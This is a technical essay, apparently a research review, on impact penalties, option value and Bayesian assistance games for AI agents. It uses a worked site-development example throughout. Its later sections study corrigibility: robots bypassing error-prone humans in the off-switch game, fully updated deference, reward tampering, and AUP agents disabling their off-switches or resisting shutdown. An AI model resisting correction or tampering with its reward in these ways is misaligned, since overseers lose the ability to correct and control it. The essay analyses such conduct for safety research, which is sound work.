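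The timing convention affects the formula slightly. In the proof, the news can first arrive one step after the agent acts. Counting from the action gives the total above, with γ in the numerator. Counting from the next state gives a weight of

w = p / (1 − (1 − p)γ)

Attainable utility preservation needs this second version, because its Q-values already include one step of discounting. With γ = 0.99, the two versions differ by only 1%, and w takes these values:

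| Arrival rate p | Average wait | Coefficient p/(1 − p) | Discount factor (1 − p)γ | Weight w on a permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 0.111 | 0.891 | 0.92 |

The weight is close to one half when p equals 1 − γ. Discounting by γ is like facing a 1 − γ chance at each step that everything ends, so if p is the same size, the news is about as likely to come before the end as after it.

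### The right coefficient in the development example

Suppose the agent has probability p of learning the outcome before its second choice. Preserving the site is then worth 5p and developing it is worth 1, so the agent should preserve it if p is above 0.2.

The attainable-utility penalty for developing is 6λ and the economist's tax on development is 5p, so the two are equal when λ = 5p/6. With this coefficient, the agent would also choose correctly if the immediate payoff were something other than 2.

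The fraction 5/6 is the share of the fall in attainable utility that consists of lost value of information. It changes from one problem to the next, and so does the right coefficient:

| | Preserve if | λ for attainable utility | λ for undiscounted relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | p > 0.2 | 5p/6 | 10p |
| Bad payoff is −1,000 | Always | p/100 | 10p |
| Restoring the site costs 6 | p > 0.5 | 2p/3 | No value works |

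No single λ works for all three problems under either penalty, even if the designer knows p exactly. If the penalty measured only the lost value of reward information, λ = p would be right in every row.

So far 10 and −12 have been present values. If they are instead amounts that the agent receives in the second period, and it discounts that period by δ, developing is worth 2 − δ and preserving is worth 5pδ. The agent should preserve the site if

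p > (2 − δ) / (5δ)

The threshold is 0.2 when δ is 1, 0.3 when δ is 0.8 and 0.6 when δ is 0.5. If δ is below one third, the agent should develop even if it is certain to learn the outcome. Discounting weakens the case for preservation because it reduces both the value of the news and the expected later loss from developing.

These thresholds apply to a single chance to learn. An agent that gets a new chance at every step can be right to wait at a much lower p. Suppose the preserved site is worth 5 whenever the news comes, while developing now has a present value of 1. With γ = 0.99, the agent should wait if p is above about 0.0025. At that threshold, the average wait is just under 400 steps.

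### How designers choose λ in practice

Krakovna and colleagues tuned their coefficient on a hidden score that a real designer would not have. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, they used a rule that needs only the task reward. They tried eight values between 0.3 and 1,000 and kept the highest one at which the agent still earned the full task reward, or 90% of it for agents that relied on a neural-network approximation. Turner and colleagues similarly suggested in 2019 that designers lower λ until the agent behaves effectively. A designer who starts high is less likely to deploy an agent that isn't cautious enough.

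Both rules assume that the agent should finish its task. This is reasonable in the box environment, where the agent can reach the goal without trapping the box. But if the task is to develop the site, a designer who follows the rules will choose a λ just under one sixth, the highest value at which the agent still develops. The agent will then develop whatever the probability p of learning the outcome first, even when p is above 0.2 and it should wait.

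The 2019 paper's looser interpretation of λ, as a belief about how wrong the task reward might be, doesn't account for the timing of learning. Two designers might both think the good and bad payoffs are equally likely, but one will learn the outcome before the second choice and the other never will. Their beliefs about the reward are identical, yet the right λ is 5/6 for the first designer and 0 for the second.

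Designers would do better to put their beliefs about the reward into the measure of lost options and use λ for the timing of corrections, which they often know more about.

### Why coefficients from different papers are not comparable

Turner and colleagues proved in 2019 that if a designer multiplies the task reward by a positive number, they must multiply the penalty weight λ by the same number to keep the best policy unchanged. The published experiments use very different rewards and penalize losses in different ways.

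| Experiment | Coefficient | Task reward | Charge for a permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2018 | 0.1 to 300 | 50 | At every step, or once with the stepwise baseline |
| Turner and colleagues, 2019 | 0.67 | 1 | Once, divided by SCALE |
| *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* | 0.3 to 1,000 | 1 | 1 − γ times the loss at each step, and the full loss at the end |
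| *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* | 0.001, rising to 0.1 | Depends on the cells built or removed | Once, averaged over the auxiliary functions |
| Turner and colleagues, 2022 | 0.01 | 0.004 per step at the goal | Once, averaged over the auxiliary functions |

The rewards in 2019 and 2022 were scaled differently, so the 67-fold difference between the coefficients doesn't mean that the 2022 agent was 67 times less cautious. In 2022, the episode continued after the agent reached the goal, so it could collect the reward again at every step. The researchers compensated by multiplying the reward by 1 − γ, or 0.004. An agent that expects to stay at the goal indefinitely therefore values it at 1 in total, the same as in 2019.

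The 2019 penalty also has to be converted, because the agent divides it by its total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. If the average attainable utility is 200, out of a possible 250, a λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.0034 for each unit of average loss. The 2022 agent's penalty is 0.01 per unit, about three times as large.

The 2022 coefficient is also high by the theory's standard. Undoing the multiplication by 0.004 gives a reward of 1 per step at the goal and a λ of 2.5. If the auxiliary rewards are in the same units as the task reward, no arrival rate can justify a λ of 2.5, because w is never above 1. A designer would need another reason to set λ that high, such as harms that the task reward omits.

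Whether the agent is penalized once or repeatedly can matter even more. An agent that permanently loses d is penalized λd once with a stepwise baseline, but up to λd/(1 − γ) in total with either of the other baselines. If the agent keeps its ordinary discount factor, giving a permanent loss of information value the weight w requires λ = w when the penalty applies once and λ = (1 − γ)w when it applies at every step without end. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, these values of λ are 0.50 and 0.005.

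Finally, the discount factor changes the size of the losses themselves. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* includes a proof that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, their attainable utilities differ by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

For k = 3, the limit is about 3 whether γ is 0.97, as in that paper, or 0.996, as in the gridworld tests. For a change the agent can't reverse, the limit is 33 with the lower γ and 250 with the higher one. Raising γ without changing λ can therefore make the penalty for permanent damage more than seven times as large while barely affecting the penalty for a short detour.

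### When the news is incomplete

The agent should give up less to wait for poor information than for good information. Suppose that in the development example, a survey is certain to arrive before the second choice and will move the chance of the good outcome from 50% to either q or 1 − q. Quasi-option value is then 11q − 6 if q is above 6/11, and zero otherwise.

| Chance after a favourable survey (q) | Quasi-option value | Matching λ for a penalty of 6 |
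|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 1.7 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 3.9 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 5 | 0.83 |

Developing now is worth 1, so waiting is the better choice only if q is above about 64%.

Fisher and Hanemann prove that quasi-option value can't be negative, using the fact that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. The same reasoning shows that, in their all-or-nothing model, replacing a survey with a more informative one never lowers quasi-option value. Economists call survey A more informative than survey B if adding random errors to A's results could produce B's.

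How much a message changes beliefs is not a good measure of its value. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes how an agent can learn a penalty for side effects from human feedback. It notes that researchers often use Kullback–Leibler divergence, or how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, to measure the information gained from feedback.

A survey that moves the chance of the good outcome from 30% to either 10% or 50% has almost six times the expected information gain of one that moves it from 50% to either 40% or 60%. But the first survey is worth nothing, because the agent would leave the site wild after either result, while the second is worth 0.6. A designer who raised λ in proportion to expected information gain would make the agent wait for the wrong survey.

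### As beliefs settle

As the agent learns, the right penalty for losing options falls on average by exactly the value of what it has learned. If a survey raises the chance of the good outcome from 50% to 70%, the quasi-option value of then learning the outcome for certain is 3.6. If the survey lowers the chance to 30%, that value is 3. The average of 3.3 plus the survey's own value of 1.7 equals the original 5.

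Quasi-option value can still rise after a surprise. It is only 0.6 for an agent that is 95% sure of the good outcome, but it rises to 4.8 if new evidence lowers that probability to 60%.

An attainable-utility penalty with fixed weights does not adjust to these changes, and updating the weights only partly fixes this. The updated penalty correctly falls to 3.6 after a favourable survey, but it rises to 8.4 after an unfavourable one because it includes the larger expected loss as well as the value of information.

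Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, study a planner who can permanently cut emissions once, at a fixed cost. The social cost of each unit of pollution fluctuates randomly around a trend that either rises or falls at a rate α. The planner continuously updates an estimate of the trend's direction by watching this social cost, and should act once the estimated probability that the trend is rising passes a threshold.

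That threshold increases over time, which Basei and colleagues interpret as a growing reluctance to rush when more information is coming in. This doesn't necessarily mean that an agent's penalty should grow as it learns, because the threshold applies to the planner's belief and does not measure the value of waiting. The planner also learns from the cost itself, and the formula for updating beliefs implies that if the planner reaches the same probability later, the current cost is lower. The planner then has less to gain from acting at once, so it needs stronger evidence.

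Their numerical results also give a reason not to base λ on overall uncertainty. Larger random fluctuations and a larger α both make future costs harder to predict, but larger fluctuations delay the policy, while a larger α brings it forward on average.

### Changing the penalty over time

If the designers have scheduled a single review, the weight on a permanent loss should rise as the review approaches. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.37 when the review is 100 steps away and 0.90 when it is 10 steps away. After the review, the weight should fall to zero unless the penalty also covers harms missing from the task reward.

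Uncertainty about the review date increases the weight, because a possible early review raises the expected discount factor more than a possible late one lowers it. If the review has the same chance of coming at every step and comes after 100 steps on average, the weight is 0.50, compared with 0.37 for a review known to come at step 100.

An agent may also be unsure whether anyone will review its work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone is monitoring it and, if so, a 1% chance of a correction at each step. The weight starts at about 0.25. After 100 steps without a correction, the chance that anyone is monitoring has fallen to 27%, and the weight has fallen to 0.13.

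Two existing schedules vary the penalty with how much training is left, not with what anyone has learned about the true objective. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* raised λ gradually so that the agent could learn its task before the penalty grew large enough to make doing nothing attractive. *My FAULT* (2026) describes a penalty on errors that the agent diagnoses in its own work. The penalty stays constant during a warm-up period, then follows a cosine curve down to zero at the final update. No published option-preserving agent appears to have a coefficient that falls as the agent learns its objective or rises before a review.

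One obstacle is that a changing penalty also changes the reward function while the agent is learning. *IncentRL* (2026) analyses a penalty with a fixed weight and explicitly excludes rewards that change during training. Designers could avoid the problem by making the agent's beliefs and the time until the next review part of the state, so that the penalty is a fixed function of a larger state. Methods that store a value for each state would then need much more memory. Ten levels of belief and a countdown of 100 steps would turn a gridworld with 50 states into one with 50,000.

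## Does a fully Bayesian agent need a separate penalty?

A fully Bayesian agent doesn't need a separate penalty if its beliefs are sound and it can plan exactly. Such an agent already accounts for what it may learn later and how it would then act differently, so an added penalty can only make its choices worse. The case for a penalty has to rest on how real agents fall short of this ideal.

### Planning over beliefs

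A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each candidate reward function and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. To plan ahead, it includes the probabilities in its state, which becomes a pair (s, b), where s describes the world and b lists the probabilities. Researchers call this Bayes-adaptive planning.

The value of a state satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines it in terms of the values of the states that may follow:

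V(s, b) = max over a of { R̄(s, a; b) + γ · E[ V(s′, b′) ] }

Here R̄(s, a; b) is the reward for action a, averaged over the candidates using the probabilities in b. The next state of the world is s′, and b′ is the agent's belief after it sees the next piece of evidence. The agent doesn't know b′ in advance, but it can calculate how likely each possible b′ is.

In the development example, where the agent has probability p of learning the outcome before its second choice, preserving has its usual value of 5p under the equation. The agent needs no separate term for option value, because V(s′, b′) already includes the value of the better choice it would make after learning the outcome.

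The same equation applies when the news leaves some doubt, since b′ can be 70% as well as 100%, and when the agent can ask questions. Suppose the agent can learn the outcome for certain by asking somebody, but asking lowers its payoff by c. Asking first is worth 5 − c and developing now is worth 1, so the agent should ask if c is below 4. In the delayed-specification game of Turner and colleagues, by contrast, the news comes from outside and the assistant cannot hurry it.

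### Counting options twice

With p = 0.1, developing is worth 1 and preserving is worth 0.5, so the agent should develop. An attainable-utility penalty with λ = 0.2 subtracts 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 from the score for developing, which lowers it to −0.2. The agent then preserves the site and gets 0.5 less on average than it would by developing.

A smaller, carefully chosen penalty does no better. The economist's tax on development is 5p, and it leads a planner who ignores learning to preserve the site whenever p is above 0.2, which is correct. A Bayesian agent that faces the same tax compares 1 − 5p with 5p, so it preserves the site whenever p is above 0.1. It counts quasi-option value twice, the mistake Fisher and Hanemann warned analysts about.

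No other choice of λ can help either, because the policy that solves the Bellman equation has the highest expected reward of any policy available to an agent with those beliefs. A penalty either leaves that policy unchanged or replaces it with one whose expected reward is no higher.

### Keeping options open without a penalty

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described an example on the podcast TalkRL. Alice has asked a robot to bake her a pie, but she is at the office and the robot can't reach her. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot makes it, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants and finishes the pie.

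This robot leaves the pie unfilled so that it can use the answer it expects, even though nobody has told it to keep its options open. It makes the crust without waiting, although it can't turn a crust back into flour, because nothing Alice might want requires the flour.

Shah contrasts this with a more common design, in which one module works out what people want and a second module acts on that. The second module can't ask questions, so it can't make a plan that depends on a later answer. It has to guess the filling or put off the whole job until the first module has finished. Shah calls the integrated design "assistance". He credits the idea to earlier work and says his own paper aims to explain its advantages.

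Another advantage is that the robot asks only questions that are relevant to its plans. It has no reason to ask Alice about wall paint before it bakes a pie, even if the answer would teach it a lot about her tastes.

The formal model behind these examples is the assistance game, which includes the delayed-specification game as a special case. Turner and colleagues give the example of an Uber driver who has no passenger yet and drives to a place where he can quickly pick up many likely customers. He needs no rule against remote suburbs, because the prospect of a request is enough reason to stay near likely customers.

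These examples show that some option-preserving behaviour doesn't require a penalty, but a robot might not behave this way if its list of pies leaves out the one Alice wants.

### When the beliefs are wrong

The overconfident designer described earlier puts the chance of the good outcome at 95% when the true odds are even. Using that probability, the agent expects 10.9 from developing and 9.5 from waiting for the news, so it develops. At the true odds, developing is worth 1 and waiting is worth 5, so the agent loses 4 in expected value even though its reasoning is flawless.

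A penalty above 1.4 would have stopped the agent, but the penalty must not depend on the same mistaken beliefs. If the attainable-utility penalty weights the two outcomes equally, it is 6λ, so any λ above about 0.23 is enough. If it uses the agent's own probabilities, it shrinks to 0.6λ, and λ has to be above about 2.3.

A committed Bayesian would reply that the designer should correct the agent's beliefs instead of adding a penalty. Suppose the designer thinks that the good outcome has a 50% chance in some share of cases like this one and a 95% chance in the rest. A penalty just large enough to stop the agent gains 4 in the first kind of case and loses 1.4 in the second, so it is worth adding if the share is above 26%. But a designer who knows the share can include it in the agent's prior, its starting probabilities. At a share of 26%, the probability of the good outcome falls from 95% to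 83%, the point at which the agent is indifferent between developing and waiting without any penalty.

The reply works when the designer can say how the agent's beliefs might be wrong, but it fails when the true reward function is missing from the agent's hypotheses. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by how well it fits the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. If the agent considers only the possibilities that the site will yield 10 or 1, the news can't change its later choice, so it sees no reason to wait. A penalty based on random goals may still protect the site in such cases, because it doesn't depend on the agent's hypotheses.

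Conflicting evidence can also mislead an agent whose list is complete. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. A method that learns from her words will be confident that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her behaviour will be confident that she prefers cake. At least one of these methods rests on a bad assumption, so multiplying their likelihoods can produce nonsense.

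For example, suppose Alice might also want pasta, and all three foods have equal prior probabilities. What she says has a likelihood of 0.95 if she wants toast, 0.001 if she wants cake and 0.05 if she wants pasta. Her behaviour has the same likelihoods, but with toast and cake swapped. Multiplying the two likelihoods for each food gives 0.00095 for toast, 0.00095 for cake and 0.0025 for pasta. After normalising, the agent is 57% sure that Alice wants pasta, which neither source favoured.

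### Sets of probabilities instead of a penalty

An agent can also handle doubtful beliefs with *imprecise probability*, which replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them, called a credal set. A cautious agent then scores each action by its lowest expected value across the set.

Suppose the agent in the development example considers any probability of the good outcome between 50% and 95% plausible. The lowest value of developing is 1, and the lowest value of waiting for certain news is 5, so the agent waits. If no news is coming, the lowest value of preserving the site is 0, so the agent develops. Comparing lowest values is better than using a fixed penalty, which would apply whether or not news is coming.

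The rule's weakness is that the designer has to choose the set. If the set includes a 1% chance of the good outcome, the lowest value of developing is about −9.8, so the agent will never develop without news, even if the true chance is 95% and it gives up 10.9.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) applies imprecise probability to AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment. Some of those hypotheses predict the future only up to a point. The missing probability can be read as the chance that the agent dies at that point, but Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to read it as total ignorance about what comes next. They compute expected utilities under that second reading using a method of averaging called the Choquet integral.

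They prove that, when utility is a sum of rewards, this gives the same values as the standard AIXI equation. Changing the interpretation therefore doesn't by itself make the standard agent more cautious. The difference could matter for other utility functions, which are the paper's main subject.

One of their examples shows that ordinary planning can already make an agent cautious. At each step, the agent can take a safe action with a reward of 1 or a risky action with a reward of 2, but the risky action has a 50% chance of ending all future rewards. With rewards discounted by half at each step, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth two thirds. The agent therefore plays safe to keep its future rewards, even without a separate penalty for closing off options.

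Wyeth and Hutter's paper covers how to define and compute such values, but not side effects. Nobody appears to have compared an imprecise-probability agent with an option penalty in the gridworlds where researchers tested the penalties.

The assistant could also rely less on its prior and learn from experience. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant and a human who play the same game over many rounds, and measures how much reward they lose in total while they learn to play it well. A bad choice in one round of this game leaves the next round intact, so a guarantee about the total loss is of little use to someone who has only one valley and can't undo a bad choice about it.

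### When exact planning costs too much

Planning with hidden information is intractable in general. Turner and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their theorem by assuming that all the information arrives at once.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier work on assistance games used about ten or fewer possible reward functions, small grids and goals such as collecting lemons. Its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward functions. No program can list that many, let alone work out how every possible answer would change the probability of each. *Scalably Solving Assistance Games*, another version of the same work by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, adds that the assistant needs an accurate model of how its users behave.

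Real agents therefore take shortcuts, and whether a penalty helps depends on the shortcut. The simplest is to replace all the candidates with the expected reward function and plan as if it were the true one, without accounting for anything the agent might learn later.

Another shortcut, called QMDP, scores each action under each candidate, assuming the agent acts perfectly for that candidate from then on, and averages the scores. In effect, this assumes that all of the agent's uncertainty will disappear after the next step. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses this method for an assistant that infers a person's goal from their actions and instructions.

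| Planner | Value of developing | Value of preserving | Choice when p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 5p | Develop |
| Expected reward function | 1 | 0 | Develop |
| QMDP | 1 | 5 | Preserve |

The planner that uses the expected reward function undervalues the preserved site whenever p is above zero, so a penalty can correct it. QMDP overvalues the site whenever p is below 1, and a penalty would make that worse. QMDP also gives the agent no reason to give up reward for an answer, because it assumes that all uncertainty will soon be resolved anyway. The agent could preserve a site for years while waiting for information it could have got by asking.

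The 2024 paper also tests an assistant that draws one goal at random from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that goal. In the development example, this assistant would develop the site half the time, because developing is the better choice when the outcome is known to be good.

More careful approximations estimate the value of a question directly. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a household assistant samples possible sets of preferences from its beliefs and forecasts how a user with each set would answer a question. It then updates its beliefs on each forecast answer and estimates how well it could do the task afterwards. This is a version of the Bellman equation that looks only one question ahead, so it may miss the value of an option that becomes useful only after several questions. It also depends on the forecasts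 being realistic.

### Does uncertainty keep an agent correctable?

So far the agent has learned from a survey or a helpful owner. It can also learn from a person trying to switch it off, and some researchers hoped that an agent uncertain about its reward function would welcome the attempt.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models the idea with a robot and a human. The robot can take an action with unknown utility U, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide. The human knows U, so a rational human allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if it is negative. The three choices are worth

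- E[U] if the robot acts
- 0 if it switches itself off
- E[ max(U, 0) ] if it lets the human decide

Deferring to the human is never worth less than acting or switching off. If U is 10 or −12 with equal chance, acting is worth −1, switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth 5. Deferring beats the better of the other two choices by 5, which is the quasi-option value from the development example. The formulas are the same, with switching off in place of leaving the valley wild.

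The result depends on two assumptions that the paper names: the robot is uncertain about what the human wants, and the human is at least somewhat rational. The more certain the robot is, the more rational the human must be for the robot to defer. In the numerical example, if the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, deferring is worth 5 − 11ε, so the robot defers unless the human errs more than 45% of the time. But a robot that is 95% sure of the good outcome can expect 8.9 from acting and 9.5 − 10.1ε from deferring, so it will bypass any human who errs more than about 6% of the time.

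Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that the robot's obedience is fragile because it depends on the robot treating a shutdown command as evidence about which actions are valuable. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a kind of assistance game in which the robot learns what the human wants by watching.) Carey gives scenarios in which the programmers' error in the set of possible reward functions removes the robot's incentive to obey.

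A mistaken prior can have a similar effect in the development example. The more the robot overestimates the chance of the good outcome, the less likely a command to stop is to change its decision. Suppose the robot is 95% sure of the good outcome, the true odds are even, and the human is right 90% of the time. If the human says stop, the robot lowers its estimate to 68% and still expects to gain 2.9 by going ahead. With the right prior, it would have put the chance of the good outcome at 10% and expected to lose 9.8.

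*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which a CIRL agent will shut down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to. One is that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown, which few people could promise. Another is that the agent knows what the human has observed, a condition that fails whenever the human notices something the agent has missed.

A related objection applies even if the robot defers at first. It defers in order to learn from the human, so it has no reason to defer once it has learned everything the human can teach it. Alignment researchers call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. The robot may still be uncertain at that point, but if its remaining doubt is about something the human doesn't know either, such as what lies under the site, it gains nothing by handing over the decision.

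This is harmless for a robot with sound beliefs, because by then it knows what people want at least as well as they can express it. But a robot with a flawed set of hypotheses will settle on the best of the wrong answers and then have no reason to let anyone correct it. Quasi-option value likewise disappears once no further news could change the decision, even if the decision is wrong.

An agent gets these benefits only if it is uncertain about the reward function. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents that are Bayesian about the state of the world but maximise a fixed reward signal. The available actions in its model include shutting down, which gives a reward of 0 forever, and tampering, which sets every later reward to a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward. A patient agent of this kind will tamper with its reward if it can, and careful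 reasoning about the world only makes it better at doing so.

An advantage of a penalty with a fixed λ is that it doesn't fade as the agent learns. The AUP agent in the gridworld tests left its off-switch alone even though it didn't model shutdown as a possible source of information. But a large enough task reward outweighs any finite penalty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose utility doesn't depend on the task. It favours non-Archimedean utilities, which let one consideration outweigh any finite amount of another.

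Carey suggests looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that the programmers got one small, verified module right rather than a whole prior. He also describes difficulties with simple ways of doing this.

### Penalising only when the agent acts

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a compromise between the penalty and the Bayesian planner. They want an agent that preserves its options while it learns about its reward function. In 2021 the exact methods required a lot of computation and worked only in environments where preserving options was not a concern, so they modified AUP instead.

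Ordinary AUP subtracts the penalty from the reward and then plans. This discourages every plan that will destroy an option at any point, including a plan to make a crust, ask about the filling and finish the pie. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave the penalty out of the planning and apply it only when the agent chooses its next action. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − λ · Impact(s, a)

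where Q(s, a) is the usual expected reward from action a and everything after it. Impact(s, a) is the average loss of attainable utility from taking a instead of doing nothing. The average runs over the agent's own distribution of reward functions, and gains don't count.

In the pie example, suppose the right pie is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the three fillings are equally likely to be right. Choosing a filling now has an expected reward of one third and an impact of about two thirds, because it rules out the other two pies. With λ = 1, an ordinary AUP agent's penalty for filling the pie exceeds the expected reward, so it has no reason to make the crust. The modified agent makes the crust because doing so has no impact and leads towards a reward. It stops before the filling, which gives somebody a chance to tell it what Alice wants.

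Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the rule in a small kitchen gridworld, where an agent can irreversibly turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast. In one test, one source of evidence favoured cake and another favoured toast, so the agent should have made dough and stopped. They compared seven ways of combining the two sources. The toast reward overwhelmed the cake reward least often with two methods of their own, which use the behaviour each source implies instead of averaging the numbers. Even with these methods, the agent sometimes did nothing at all.

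Another test shows that the options an agent should preserve still depend heavily on the prior. In this test, both sources strongly favoured either cake or toast and mildly favoured pasta. If each source might be wrong about any single dish, Alice could want only pasta, so the agent should save the flour. If one of the sources is right about every dish, the agent should make the dough. No method did both, because the two goals conflict. The agent preserves an option only if doing so is worthwhile under its distribution.

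The tests also left out the step that justifies the pause, which is someone answering the agent's question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues left active learning for later work.

The formula could also make the agent postpone a task indefinitely. When the agent computes Q for doing nothing, it assumes that it will fill the pie at the next step. With the paper's discount factor of 0.98, waiting appears to lose less than 0.01 in value, so any λ above about 0.01 is enough to make the agent pause. At the next step it makes the same calculation and pauses again. Waiting is the right choice if the chance of Alice answering is above about 1% at each step, but if she is never coming home, the agent will never fill the pie.

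## Whose options does the agent preserve?

In economic models of option value, a single planner chooses what to build, learns what the site is worth and receives the benefits. An AI agent chooses the actions, but people find out what they want and live with the result. The usual penalties for lost options measure only what the agent could still achieve.

It doesn't matter whose options the agent preserves if people will always act through the agent. In the delayed-specification game, the human reveals the true reward function and the assistant pursues it, so the human can use any option the assistant has kept. The economic idea of option value doesn't carry over if the agent leaves, stops taking instructions, or has different abilities from the people it works for.

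Suppose the agent in the development example can restore a developed site at no cost, but people can't restore it at all. The attainable-utility penalty for developing is then zero, because the agent could reverse the damage. If the agent has moved to another job by the second period, people are left with 10 or −12 and have lost the full quasi-option value of 5. If people could restore the site at no cost and the agent couldn't, the agent would incur a penalty of 6λ for a change that doesn't reduce people's flexibility.

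### Why a gain in ability can be a problem

An agent can also increase its own options by reducing people's options. Turner proves in his thesis that, in a range of environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation.

An objective that rewards average attainable utility gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, whatever its task. Suppose the agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Being off is the best state for only one reward function in ten. An agent that stays on can choose the best of the ten states and gets an average reward of about 0.91, while an agent that people switch off gets an average of 0.5.

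Shutdown matters because people need both an agent that could pursue the right goal and, as Turner and colleagues pointed out in 2019, designers who can still correct it. An agent that hides from its designers may keep all its abilities, but people can no longer benefit from them.

In the earlier off-switch example, staying on forever is worth 250 under the agent's auxiliary reward function and being off is worth 0. The table compares three ways of counting this difference, without rescaling. In the last column, the agent presses its own off-switch when it would stay on by default.

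| What the penalty counts | Disabling the switch when shutdown is the default | Switching itself off when staying on is the default |
|---|---|---|
| Gains offset losses | Bonus of 250λ | Penalty of 250λ |
| Losses only | 0 | Penalty of 250λ |
| Gains and losses both penalised | Penalty of 250λ | Penalty of 250λ |

Only the last method discourages both actions. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because they want an agent that accepts shutdown but has no incentive to shut itself down. Their gridworld results fit this reasoning, since the agent penalised only for losses disabled its off switch.

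The protection also depends on the baseline. In the comments on Krakovna's *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), Turner discussed using the agent's current state as the baseline. The agent is currently on, so accepting shutdown would count as a loss of 250 and disabling the switch would count as no change. Penalising both gains and losses would then encourage the agent to resist shutdown.

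### What it costs to penalise gains

An agent that is penalized for gains in attainable utility has a reason not to make improvements. Suppose somebody has already developed the site, and the agent could find a way to restore it for free. Its attainable utility under the bad reward function would rise from −12 to 0, for an average change of 6. The agent's penalty would be 6λ, the same as for developing the site. For people who are about to learn the outcome, the discovery would raise the site's expected value from −1 to 5.

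Limiting the agent's gains can also protect people indirectly. In the same discussion, Koen Holtman argued that power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more parties with different goals interact, so researchers need models with at least two players. Turner replied that the agent shouldn't need to account for other people's power directly, as long as it doesn't gain much power for itself. But he accepted that some losses, such as a broken vase on the other side of the planet, are too far away to ever affect the agent's attainable utility.

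Turner's approach could plausibly prevent an agent from taking control, which he considers the more important problem. It is less useful against ordinary side effects, where the agent may destroy an option that only other people had.

### Rewarding what other people can do next

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, replace the agent's future prospects with those of other people. The agent completes its task first, and the others then use the same environment, following fixed policies. At the last step of its task the agent receives

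α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · F(s)

where r is its task reward, s is the state it leaves behind, and F(s) measures how well the others can expect to do from there. The weights α₁ and α₂, called caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own task and the others' prospects count.

In the main version, F is the others' expected future return:

F(s) = Σ P(V) · V(s)

Each V is a possible value function for someone who may come next, and P(V) is its probability. If there is one such person, and they will know their goal and pursue it as well as they can, F is the average attainable utility from the earlier theory, calculated with that person's abilities instead of the agent's.

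In the development example, suppose the site's next owner will learn the outcome before deciding. With both coefficients and γ set to 1, developing scores 2 − 1 = 1 and preserving scores 5, as in the economist's calculation. If the next owner will learn nothing, preserving scores 0 and the agent should develop. So this objective can account for future learning if the designer builds it into the value functions.

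Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen. They compared it with an ordinary agent and with one that considered only how well it could do the next person's task itself, a simplified form of the future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues. The first number in each cell is how many extra steps the agent took. The second is how many the next person needed, or "never" if they couldn't finish.

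| Reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own task only | 0, never | 0, never | 0, never | 0, 0 |
| Agent's own future abilities | 1, 0 | 1, never | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Others' expected return | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, both modified agents closed the fridge, which kept the remaining food from spoiling. In Peanut, the next person had an allergy the agent didn't have. The agent that considered only its own abilities cleaned the kitchen but didn't disinfect it, so the next person still couldn't cook. In Salt, this agent was tall and put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter person took longer to get it.

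Both modified agents also turned on the oven in Cookies, which saved the next person two steps. It is safe for an agent to gain from helping this way because the options belong to someone else.

The researchers gave the agent accurate information about who would come next, so they tested how useful that information is but not how an agent might get it. They warn that a wrong distribution over value functions could lead to harmful behaviour. The agent may also put off finishing its task to avoid the penalty for the state it leaves behind. The researchers prove that this can't happen with the main version if future rewards are undiscounted, every step has a cost, and some policy is sure to finish the task.

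### Empowerment and the bystander

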